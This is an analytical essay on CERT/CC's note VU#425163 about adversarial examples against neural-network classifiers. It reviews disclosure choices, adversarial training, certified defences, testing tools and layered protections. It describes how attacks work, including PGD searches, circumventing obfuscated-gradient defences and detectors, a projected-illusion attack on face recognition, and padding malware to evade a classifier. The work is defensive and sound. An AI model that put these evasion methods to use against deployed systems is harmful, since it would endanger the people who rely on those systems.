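The machine-learning habit of publishing attacks without waiting is easier to defend than it sounds, because an attack on neural networks in general has no vendor to warn, and delay keeps it from people trying to build defences. Waiting is much easier to justify when the target is one company's product, where a few weeks might allow a fix. The MD5 researchers combined the two approaches. They had published the basic technique openly in 2007, and they held back the improvements that made it practical.

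Spring and colleagues found some grounds for optimism within machine learning, where OpenAI had spread the release of its text generator GPT-2 over six months. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was delaying its own model, not news of a flaw in someone else's. Their comparison with medical devices is better. Device makers and security teams also had little in common at first, but over several years they built working relations, partly through regulation and partly through an industry group for sharing security information.

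CERT/CC published VU#425163 without warning any vendor, as is usual in machine learning. It justified this on the grounds that the information was already public.

### Why publish at all?

CERT/CC doesn't explain in the note why it published without a vendor to notify. It mentions that practitioners and vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use, but only as a reason the impact is uncertain. This is also a reason to publish, because a public warning can reach those CERT/CC can't identify. CERT/CC doesn't draw that conclusion, though it probably thought of it.

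The workshop paper gives a more explicit motive. Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who study these flaws and the people who run the systems, and concluded that communication was failing, "likely at multiple points". They wanted to create what the historian Peter Galison calls a trading zone, where groups that speak different technical languages exchange things both find valuable, such as an identifier for a flaw. They admitted that an ID wouldn't solve the coordination problems, but thought it might start conversations. The paper discusses a hypothetical CVE ID and dates from seven months after the note, so it is good evidence of what they cared about but weaker evidence of why they published in March.

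*Managing Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2021 Software Engineering Institute podcast with Spring, VanHoudnos and Householder, makes a similar point. Its description criticizes the existing taxonomies of attacks for not being "organized around operational concerns".

The timing suggests another motive. CERT/CC published its notes on MD5 and on Spectre and Meltdown a day after each attack became public, but no comparable attack seems to have become public in mid-March 2020, when this note appeared. The most recent event in the note is the projector attack on a Tesla in January, the same month that the US standards agency NIST stopped taking comments on its draft terminology for attacks on machine learning. Galyardt, VanHoudnos and Spring published comments on the draft that year, and the workshop paper criticises it for ignoring the standard vocabulary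 of computer security. CERT/CC probably chose the date itself, perhaps partly to test the limits of its usual format, and it certainly used the note for that purpose in October.

### What else CERT/CC could have done

CERT/CC had at least four alternatives.

CERT/CC could have proposed additions to the weakness entry CWE-1039, but CWE entries are useful mostly to people who build software or classify its flaws. They are of little use to an organisation that has already bought a classifier.

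The SEI could instead have published a guidance document. It had already published two in 2019: a report on evaluating machine-learning tools for cybersecurity, which the note cites, and a list of practices for AI engineering. Guidance would have had room for the things the note leaves out, such as how large a change the attacker can make and which systems are at risk. But people have to go looking for guidance, while security teams already follow vulnerability notes.

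CERT/CC could publish a separate note for each product. This can work well, as with its note on Cylance's antivirus software, from which customers can learn that their product is affected and whom to ask. But somebody has to break each product first, so customers of untested products would get no warning.

Researchers already knew about the flaw and CERT/CC had no fix to offer, but the people who deploy classifiers often didn't know about it. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, describes too many organisations adopting machine learning as "oblivious to their vulnerabilities". The note evidently didn't solve this. In *Jim Dempsey and Jonathan Spring on Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Patja, Pell and colleagues (2023) still suggested that the problem might not be getting enough attention from policymakers or researchers.

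A guidance document looks like the best of these options, but a short note that linked to a longer document would have been better than either a note or a guidance document alone. VU#425163 comes fairly close by linking to the 2019 report, but that report is about security tools, and most classifiers are used for other purposes.

### Is it worth warning people who can't patch?

The main argument against publishing is that warnings use up attention. With about 55 new CVE IDs a day in 2019, security staff have to ignore most of what they see, and an advisory with no remedy may make them more likely to ignore the next one. Spring and colleagues described a similar problem, in which CVE IDs for algorithms would show owners exactly which systems were vulnerable, with "nothing for anyone to do about it". They called that a bit overly dramatic, since an owner can still decide that a system isn't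 worth the risk, or limit its access.

A single note is a small burden. VU#425163 has no CVE ID, so it adds no item to anyone's queue, and reading it takes a few minutes. The objection would be more serious if CERT/CC regularly published similar notes on support vector machines, decision trees and every other kind of model that researchers have fooled.

Lohn and Hoffman argue for warning users even when a vendor can't or won't fix a flaw, because the users then bear the risk and most need to know about it. They compare machine-learning systems to old software that its maker no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because it still depended on Windows XP. Vendors of machine-learning systems may have good reasons to leave flaws unfixed, even ordinary bugs. OpenAI found a bug that affected its language model GPT-3 and decided that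 fixing it wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million to retrain the model.

Lohn and Hoffman also warn against a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design". The policy's rationale is that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. Applied to machine learning, the same reasoning would leave users uninformed about flaws in a very large number of systems. Their brief isn't entirely independent support for CERT/CC, since they thank Spring for his feedback, but the argument is good.

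Lohn and Hoffman's example justifies a more specific warning than the one CERT/CC gave. Their smartphone owner, who is deciding whether to switch off face recognition, knows which feature is at risk. Readers of VU#425163 first have to find out which of their systems contain a neural network, and the note doesn't suggest asking the vendor. The note is most useful to companies that train their own classifiers, because they know how they trained them and can run the attack software on their own models.

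CERT/CC's principle for these decisions, given in *CVD in a Nutshell*, is to help defenders act without adding to attackers' advantage. VU#425163 gave attackers almost nothing new, so even a modest benefit to defenders would justify publishing it. Publication would be harder to justify if the note had revealed a new attack.

Spring later put more of the burden on manufacturers. After moving to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, he wrote with Christine Lai in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI systems must be secure to use out of the box. Even though no one owns gradient descent, that is a reasonable demand to make of Apple or Tesla, because they choose what their classifiers control and what happens when the classifiers fail.

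## Adversarial training and testing: the note's first recommendation

Companies that train their own classifiers are the ones that can act on the first recommendation in VU#425163. CERT/CC recommends that anyone whose model must handle adversarial input train it on adversarial examples and test it against known attacks. It calls adversarial training "the only well-tested defense" against this kind of attack, but says it makes an attack significantly harder without guaranteeing that the model is safe.

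### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The other symbols mean the same as in CERT/CC's formula, which has no "max". The "max" makes the points right next to each photograph count towards the loss.

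For a neural network, nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so the training program searches for it. It does the following for each small batch of pictures:

1. It moves each picture to a random point within the budget.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has gone over the budget, it moves the pixel back to the limit.
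4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds for CIFAR-10, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
5. It takes one ordinary gradient descent step on the parameters, using the altered pictures and their correct labels.

The search in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Step 5 is gradient descent, the algorithm that CERT/CC blames for the vulnerability, so the recommended defence still uses it for training, but with a different loss.

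Step 5 lowers the worst-case loss, by a classical theorem, if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

The linear classifier from earlier shows how adversarial training changes the parameters. Suppose a certain pixel is 3 brightness steps above the midpoint in a typical cat picture and 3 steps below it in a typical dog picture. Ordinary training gives the pixel a positive weight because it helps slightly in telling cats from dogs. An attacker who can move it by 8 steps can turn the cat's +3 into −5, which is even further below the midpoint than a typical dog's −3. The pixel now counts against the right answer, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Pixels that are typically more than 8 steps from the midpoint keep their weight.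 The new classifier is harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, because it ignores many faint clues.

Adversarial training depends on the quality of the search for adversarial examples. When Mądry and colleagues replaced PGD with a single large step, their networks learned to resist examples made that way but not those made with PGD. The size of the network also matters. Some small networks put every picture in the same class when trained this way, although they could learn the ordinary task.

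### The cost of training

Each round of the search needs a gradient, which takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Seven rounds and the update therefore take about eight times as much computing as ordinary training. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Xie, Wu and colleagues used 30 rounds on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and estimated that this took about 30 times the usual amount of computing. One of their networks took 52 hours to train on 128 graphics processors.

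Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a much higher figure of 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computing, citing Mądry and colleagues. The search alone can't account for that, but the larger network might. Mądry and colleagues made the network's layers ten times wider, which takes roughly 100 times the arithmetic, and the search multiplies that by eight, to about 800. A company that already uses a large network would need extra computing only for the search.

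### How much robustness it buys

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, keep a public table of defended models. They run the same automated set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on each model, and replace the result if somebody finds a stronger attack. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the table and an older copy of RobustBench from late 2020 give these figures:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
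|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model from 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model in the newer table, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The second row best supports the words "well-tested". Mądry and colleagues originally reported 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Three years of better attacks lowered that by less than two percentage points, while the accuracy of many other defences from the same period fell to almost zero.

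The last row is probably still close to the state of the art. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench listed for this budget, and the newest were from 2024. It gives 75.28% for a model that Croce and colleagues list at 73.10%. The lower figure is safer to use because it presumably comes from a stronger attack.

Even at 73.71%, an attacker can still fool the best network on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. An attacker who can choose the picture needs about five tries on average.

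CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, RobustBench uses half the budget, 4/255, and the results are still worse. Bunzel found that RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 46.7% under attack.

### The lost accuracy

In the table, the best defended network is only one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary one. Bunzel's main complaint is that this comparison is too favourable to the defence, because the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy. The best defended network makes about 6.3 mistakes per hundred pictures, more than twelve times as many as the 0.5 made by the best ordinary one.

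This comparison is a little unfair to the defended models, since the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs. Bunzel therefore compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same design, or of a related design if he couldn't find a figure for the same one. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, where every pair had the same design.

Lohn and Hoffman illustrate the loss with the winning entry in a competition. They write that its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, that it trained on over a billion images, and that attackers still fooled it more than half of the time. They cite Xie and colleagues, whose paper shows that these figures come from different places:

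- The fall from 78.91% to 62.32% belongs to a baseline network. Xie and colleagues improved it with "denoising" blocks, which filter the network's internal signals, and the improved version fell from 79.08% to 65.30%.
- The winning entry had still more of these blocks and a different base network. It classified 50.6% of the contest's pictures correctly, so it failed slightly less than half of the time. This was a strict test, since a picture counted only if the entry got it right against all 48 attackers. With full access and 100 rounds of search, an attacker brought the entry down to 40.4%, which does fit "more than half".
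- The training set had 1.28 million images. Training went through it 110 times with 30 rounds of search each time, which makes about 4 billion altered images. That may be where "over a billion" comes from.

Lohn and Hoffman's general point still holds after these corrections, but the example is out of date. Xie and colleagues trained with a budget of 16/256, about four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and the contest allowed 32/256, so the older results aren't directly comparable with today's.

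### When the trade is worth making

Raff and colleagues ask when a company should accept the lost accuracy. In their simplest model, the ordinary classifier has accuracy A, the robust one loses z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. An attack always fools the ordinary classifier and never does better than chance mistakes against the robust one. If every mistake costs the same, robust training breaks even when

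z = A × p

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier can afford to lose only 0.95 points.

Robust training lowers the average ImageNet model's accuracy by 8.5 points from about 81.6%, so by this formula attacks would have to make up more than 10% of its inputs before the training improved overall accuracy. The true threshold is higher, because Raff and colleagues deliberately assume that robust training stops every attack. If the robust model classifies 46.7% of attacked images correctly, the break-even share rises to about 15%, and few classifiers face that many attacks.

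Raff and colleagues later drop their weakest assumption, that all mistakes are equally harmful. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the average ImageNet model is worth using when a successful attack does about 180 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The photo sorter would never meet that condition, but a door camera might well, since an employee it fails to recognise can try again, while a burglar it lets in may empty the office.

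Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, and cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the job. CERT/CC partly anticipates this conclusion by recommending adversarial training for models that "must be exposed to adversarial input". But it doesn't mention that adversarial training reduces accuracy and takes more computing, and a company needs to know both to decide whether to use it.

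### Attacks outside the budget

Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change in the set S. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the method's main limits, along with lost accuracy and poor scaling to large models.

The road stickers and eyeglass frames in the note's examples change a small part of the picture by far more than 8/255, so a network trained with that budget has no particular protection against them. A carmaker could include stickers in S instead, but it would have to guess their sizes, shapes and positions, and an attacker could choose something else.

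Making a classifier resist one kind of change can make it worse at handling another. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage to a picture. Lohn and Hoffman give a military example in which a defence against attacks that hide a tank could make it easier to fake the presence of one.

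One response is to test a model with more than one measure of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated tool that attacks ten RobustBench models while limiting the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean distance, or the sum of all the changes. It claims that this exposes failures that a single measure would miss. But all three limit the numerical size of the change, and none describes a change like adding a sticker.

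### Pre-processing and hidden gradients

CERT/CC advised against pre-processing and hiding gradients because both fail against an attacker who knows about them. Pre-processing, such as compressing a picture, is meant to remove the attacker's changes. Hiding the gradient is meant to stop the attacker from working out which way to change each pixel.

Hiding the gradient fails because the classifier still misclassifies the same inputs. If the linear classifier returned only "cat" or "dog" without its score, a tiny change to one pixel would usually leave the answer unchanged, and the attacker would have no gradient to follow. But moving all the pixels by slightly more than 6.6/255 in the same directions as before would still change the answer from "cat" to "dog". The attacker only needs another way to find those directions, such as a stand-in model.

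Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full access, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, sometimes by accident. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially, without exceeding the budgets that the defenders had set. They had a method for each way in which a gradient can go missing:

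- A defence may contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the defence normally, but calculates the gradient as if the step had left the picture alone. This works because a cleaned-up picture has to look much like the original.
- A defence may change the picture at random, for example by resizing it. The attacker averages the gradient over many random versions.
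- A defence may put the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, which avoids the chain.

Four of the seven defences ended with 0% accuracy when used alone, and two others with 5% and 9%. The two defences that didn't hide gradients were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, as originally claimed.

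After this, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, though nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Most added no robustness. CERT/CC cites this study, published a month before the note.

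One of the thirteen defenses was a detector for altered pictures. It rejected a picture if a little random noise changed the network's answer too much, which suggests a fragile label. It also rejected a picture if an attack needed too many steps to change the label, which suggests an unnaturally confident one. The defenders had tested it with an attack that had four simultaneous goals and did badly. Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified picture, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

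They also found that adding some of these defences to adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. A company that combines defences for extra protection could therefore end up with a less robust classifier.

These studies don't prove that pre-processing can never work, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the ideas they broke may still have merit. Lohn and Hoffman, writing two years after CERT/CC, list pre-processing among the mitigations that deserve more investment. Pre-processing may help against an attacker who has only query access or doesn't know about it. Against the informed attacker that CERT/CC had in mind, the evidence strongly supports CERT/CC's position.

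CERT/CC's advice on this point is still sound. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, found that evaluations with adaptive attacks were still far from providing guaranteed robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a "persistent cycle" of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them, and concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text.

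### Defences with a proof

CERT/CC doesn't mention certified defences, although they already existed in March 2020. Athalye and colleagues left two out of their 2018 study because those defences made provable claims. Croce and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Cohen and colleagues as an example of concrete guarantees.

That method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Moving the original picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. If each copy gets the winning label with probability p, the label is certain to stay the same within a Euclidean distance of

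R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.25, which makes a picture very grainy, and 90% of the copies get the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.32. Changing all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture by ε moves it a distance of 55.4 ε, so the guarantee covers changes to every input of up to about 1.5/255. The usual limit of 8/255 corresponds to a distance of 1.74, more than five times the radius.

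More computing helps only up to a point, because the program has to estimate p from the votes. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is only about 0.99993. That gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 for this noise, which covers uniform changes of about 4.4/255. Certifying one picture this way takes 100,000 runs of the network. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p falls.

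A certificate's usefulness depends on its radius. If the proof is correct, no attack can succeed inside the radius, so an attacker has to use larger changes that people still overlook. According to the 2021 survey, Ghiasi and colleagues designed a "Shadow Attack" against certified defences.

Certified defences wouldn't have solved CERT/CC's problem, because their guarantees cover only small perturbations and take a lot of computation. But leaving them out made the note's advice slightly wrong, because some of them add noise to the input, a form of pre-processing that works even if the attacker knows all about it.

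### Testing against known attacks

For testing, CERT/CC recommends three free software libraries with ready-made versions of popular attacks and defences: Cleverhans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An engineer loads a model and some labelled pictures, chooses an attack and a limit on how much it may change each picture, and gets back the altered pictures and the share that fooled the model.

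Standard attack implementations prevent some mistakes. The detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been tested with a custom version of PGD that left out a step that makes every pixel move by the same amount. One form of the attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time, while a variant that normally performs about the same succeeded 32% of the time. The detector also used the faulty code to count the steps an attack needed, so it was probably weaker than it would have been with a library's version.

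The choice of attack still matters. Croce and colleagues show this with an adversarially trained network and 50 test pictures. The basic PGD attack in Foolbox reduced the network's accuracy to 58%, while a version of AutoAttack that used only two of its four attacks reduced it to 52%. The difference is only three pictures, but anyone who stopped after the first test would have thought the network more robust than it was.

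A deeper problem, which Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem, is that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. They therefore regard passing earlier attacks as "a useful sanity check" and want each defence to face attacks designed by hand for its weakest parts. They also doubt that automated tools can replace this work. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they examined, and in two cases it was less effective than their own attacks.

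Croce and colleagues are more optimistic about automation, but only because they restrict which defences they accept. RobustBench generally excludes models that have no useful gradient, behave randomly, or run a search while classifying. They argue that standard attacks mostly give an accurate estimate of robustness for the remaining models. Four published defences in the older table had an accuracy below 2% under attack, which shows that such attacks can be useful.

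The two positions are fairly compatible. A company that uses ordinary adversarial training can learn a lot from AutoAttack. But if it adds its own detector or clean-up step, it needs someone to study that design and try to break it, and few companies employ such a person.

Athalye and colleagues also give some simple checks of whether a test works. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can replace the picture entirely. A larger budget should fool the model more often than a smaller one, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with query access. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably broken, and the model's good score is not evidence that it is robust. *Auto-ART* automates one such check by looking for a large gap between the results of full-access and query-access attacks.

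Testing against known attacks, as CERT/CC advises, is therefore a good way to find vulnerable models. A model that keeps only 5% of its accuracy under PGD isn't robust, but one that keeps 70% may be robust, or its testers may not have found the right attack yet.

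## Defence in depth: the note's second recommendation

The second recommendation in VU#425163 concerns everything around the model, because an attack that nobody has tried yet may fool a model that passed every test. Defence in depth means using several protections, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A bank, for example, has alarms and a vault as well as locks on its doors.

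CERT/CC covers defence in depth in three sentences and a reference, without naming any protections. It writes that a machine-learning tool is "not different from other software in this regard" and belongs in "an ecosystem that supports and defends it from adversarial manipulation". This matters most for security tools, because their job exposes them to hostile input.

The reference is to *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Spring, Fallon and colleagues, 2019), an SEI guide for managers considering such a tool. It lists seven questions to ask before choosing one. Under the question about attacks, it tells buyers to find out how the tool resists well-documented attacks and what will limit the damage if one succeeds. A supplier's answer should admit that no protection is fail-safe. The guide also calls for a risk assessment and a monitoring plan for every tool. Under the question about alternatives,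 it suggests predicting how attackers will respond, because a tool is a poor choice if a week of an attacker's work forces its owner to spend three months redeveloping it.

The guide is more useful than the note, but it still mostly tells buyers what to ask.

### Finding the affected systems

Owners can't protect a classifier they don't know they have. Scanners don't help much, because they look for product versions, and a version number doesn't show how a supplier trained the model inside a door camera. Spring and colleagues expected that staff would have to identify such systems mostly by manually adding notes to their inventories. They also observed that companies often leave trained models out of those inventories.

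Some models also change after delivery. Lohn and Hoffman point out that a phone's face unlock may adapt to its owner, so an input that fools one phone may not fool another with the same software. They expect that security teams will need to run trial attacks as well as scans.

The search is easier if the owner ignores how each model was trained, which is a poor guide to whether it is fragile, since classifiers built without gradient descent can be fragile too. The owner could instead list every product that sorts pictures, sounds, messages or files into categories, and ask who can influence its inputs and what happens automatically after a wrong answer. A building manager can answer both questions about a door camera without knowing anything about neural networks. The bottling line comes off the list because strangers can't reach its camera, and the photo sorter because its mistakes hardly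 matter.

### A face-recognition gate

Suppose the door camera opens an office's street door whenever it recognises an employee. Anyone on the pavement can show it a face, and try again another day if that fails. Letting a stranger into the building is a worse error than rejecting an employee, who loses only a minute at the reception desk.

Spring and colleagues name five places where an operator could act against an adversarial pattern. The measures below are examples of what each could mean at this door:

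| Layer | Possible change | After the camera has accepted the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A guard watches the door and asks people to take off hats and glasses | The guard can still stop him |
| Sensor | A depth camera replaces the ordinary one | No further help |
| Upstream filter | Software rejects pictures that don't seem to show a live face | No further help |
| Run-time monitoring | An alarm sounds if the "employee" is on leave or already inside | The alarm still works, but the door is open |
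| Downstream decision | The door also requires a card, and opens only into the lobby | Both limits still work |

The sensor and the filter make the camera harder to fool, but they don't help once it has made a mistake. The filter may also be weaker than it looks, because it is often another trained model. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects an image into the scene. The attacker uses consumer electronics to put the illusion between his face and the camera. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source face recognition models and also got past three programs that detect fake faces. One attack can therefore defeat both the recogniser and its filter, so an owner can't assume that they fail independently. A guard, however, would probably notice the device in front of the attacker's face.

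Monitoring has a different problem, which is false alarms. In an example from Spring, Fallon and colleagues, one event in 10,000 is malicious and a detector correctly classifies 99% of both malicious and benign events. In a million events, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones but also raises 9,999 false alarms. About 99% of its alarms are false, so people learn to ignore them.

The gate has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 500 entries a day and a 1% error rate, a detector of suspicious faces would raise about five false alarms a day to catch a burglar who might come once in several years. Checking each match against the leave calendar and a record of who is inside should cause fewer false alarms, and it doesn't depend on the picture. But it only catches a burglar who impersonates an employee who is on leave or already inside.

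The downstream decision is probably the best place to spend money, provided that the owner combines the checks correctly. Suppose the burglar has a 90% chance of fooling the camera and a 5% chance of getting a working card. If the door requires both and the chances are independent, he gets in 4.5% of the time. If the card is instead a fallback for employees whom the camera rejects, he has two ways in and his chance rises to 90.5%, so the same equipment no longer provides defence in depth.

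### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that measures of this kind usually make hardening the model unnecessary. In their cost model, such measures reduce p, the share of inputs that are attacks, without the loss of accuracy that comes with robust training. They admit that the measures also have drawbacks, such as inconveniencing users.

There are two main suggestions against altered inputs. The first is to restrict when the model makes a prediction, for example by requiring a payment card to sign up or by adding hand-written rules. The second is to replace the model regularly, because an attack designed for the old model may not work on the new one. In the tests cited, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it.

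The other suggestion is to put an upper bound on p by auditing a random sample of the model's decisions, labelling the inputs carefully. If an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no attacks, p is below 1% with about 95% confidence. That is often enough to show that a robust model isn't worth the lost accuracy, as long as all mistakes are about equally bad. It doesn't help much with the gate, where letting in a single burglar matters. Showing that fewer than one entry in 100,000 is an attack would take about 300,000 audits, and the auditor would have to recognise any attack in the sample.

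Raff and colleagues' most convincing case is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals stole photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live people, and obtained $77 million. The researchers recommend registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key to sign with, so that someone with only a photograph would fail, however good the deepfake.

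Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have an easier route than attacking the model. A burglar, for example, can often follow an employee through the door. This argument gets weaker as a company's other security improves, and they accept that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and advise banks, government bodies and companies that supply models to others to prioritise it sooner.

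The argument is weakest in its ratings of how likely each attack is, which Raff and colleagues say rest partly on "our judgment". They rate full-access attacks as impractical in most cases, because an attacker who knows everything about a model has probably already broken into the company and can do worse things there. That is reasonable for a model on a company's own server, but much less so for one inside a product on sale, because the attacker can buy a copy, as the researchers who took apart a Tesla's software showed. Raff and colleagues recognise this exception, but it covers many products, including phones, cars and antivirus software.

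### The malware filter

Antivirus software is the hardest case for their argument. In reviewing eight published attacks, they call robust methods "one of the only viable options" for Cylance, whose classifier accepted malicious files after harmless material was added to them.

The gate's protections would not work for a malware filter. The filter can't refuse files from strangers, because its purpose is to examine them. Home users can install the product, so an attacker can too. He can test thousands of versions of a file in private, where the victim's monitoring can't detect the failures, and then send the victim one that gets past the filter.

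Defences downstream of the filter can still limit the damage from a file that gets past it. A company can run unfamiliar programs under accounts with few permissions, and it can keep backups that those accounts can't reach. These measures may not stop the file from stealing a document that the user is allowed to read.

Hardening the classifier is therefore more useful here than at the gate, and it can be easier if the designer knows how attackers behave. If attackers add harmless material to a file, the designer can build a classifier whose maliciousness score never falls as the file gets longer. Raff and colleagues cite a malware detector of this kind. It wouldn't stop every trick, since they also report that malware can evade modern antivirus products without any machine learning through "packing", a common way of scrambling a program's contents.

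CERT/CC was right that defence in depth is particularly important for security tools, which unfortunately also have the fewest layers available.

### Accepting the risk or withdrawing the system

The remaining choices are to accept the risk or to stop using the classifier. Spring and colleagues define a fix as either a patch that removes the flaw or the retirement of the flawed system. By that definition VU#425163 has a fix, since an owner can always retire the classifier, but CERT/CC doesn't mention this.

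Withdrawal makes sense only if the replacement is better. The office could go back to cards, but employees lose cards and lend them to each other. A card with a PIN is probably safer than the camera alone, and the camera with a card may be safer than either. The SEI guide's question about alternatives is most useful here, because buyers who have already decided on face recognition tend not to ask it.

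An owner can also decide that a system is valuable enough to justify the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a burglar gets in by fooling the camera and does $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $500 a year, so a cheap keypad is worth buying, but a full-time guard isn't unless he has other duties. However, the 1% is a guess, and nobody seems to have good data to replace it. Lohn and Hoffman recommend better risk assessment for this reason, and expect these decisions to shift from vendors to users. They also describe a compromise in which phone owners keep face unlock but decide which data is too sensitive to store on the phone.

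Accepting a risk on someone else's behalf is harder to defend. The owner of the office mostly risks his own property, but a carmaker that accepts the risk of road stickers also accepts it for the people in the oncoming lane.

### Advice that fits any software

The obvious criticism of the second recommendation is that it applies equally to a database or a web server. CERT/CC more or less concedes this by writing that machine-learning tools are no different. Spring and colleagues also acknowledged the problem, writing that a CVE ID for the flaw "could give only general advice". They knew of no public discussion of how to build a machine-learning system that isolates the algorithm from attackers, even though they recommended this in the note.

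General advice can be more specific than this. Spring and colleagues give the example of Windows file sharing, where the standard precaution is to offer the service only on a trusted local network, never on the internet. That advice takes one sentence, and administrators can check whether they have followed it. A similar sentence for classifiers might have been: "If strangers can choose the input, don't let the classifier's answer alone trigger anything you can't undo."

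Adding a second trained model may protect a system less than its owner expects, because both models can fail on the same input, as in the illusion at the gate. A different kind of check behind the first model is safer.

Newer guidance puts more emphasis on what is special about machine-learning systems. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which it describes as voluntary guidance on identifying, addressing and managing the risks. The taxonomy succeeds a draft that Spring and colleagues had criticised for leaving out failures in deployed systems. According to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, it describes AI systems as "uniquely vulnerable" to attacks at every stage from training to deployment. An owner doing a risk assessment can use it to look beyond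 altered inputs to attacks that VU#425163 leaves out, such as poisoning and the theft of private data. It doesn't promise complete protection either. SecurityWeek reported that NIST warned in an earlier edition that there was no foolproof method for protecting AI systems.

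## How security and machine-learning researchers received the note

Very few people seem to have discussed VU#425163 in public. There is little sign that security staff or machine-learning researchers argued for or against it in the weeks after 19 March 2020.

### The first weeks

The note went through the usual channels for security notices. By 26 March it had an entry in Japan Vulnerability Notes, a public database that CERT/CC's Japanese counterpart runs with a government-backed agency. The database regularly carries CERT/CC's notes, so the entry is evidence of routine more than of concern about the flaw.

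The Japanese title is a little more careful than the original. It translates roughly as "Problem in which it is possible to create inputs that cause wrong identification in machine-learning models that use gradient descent", which omits the original's "arbitrary". It also uses the ordinary Japanese word for a problem, while other entries from that week, such as one on a message-board program, use the word for a vulnerability. That could be a translator's habit, but it fits the doubts of the CERT/CC analysts who wanted to call the flaw a weakness.

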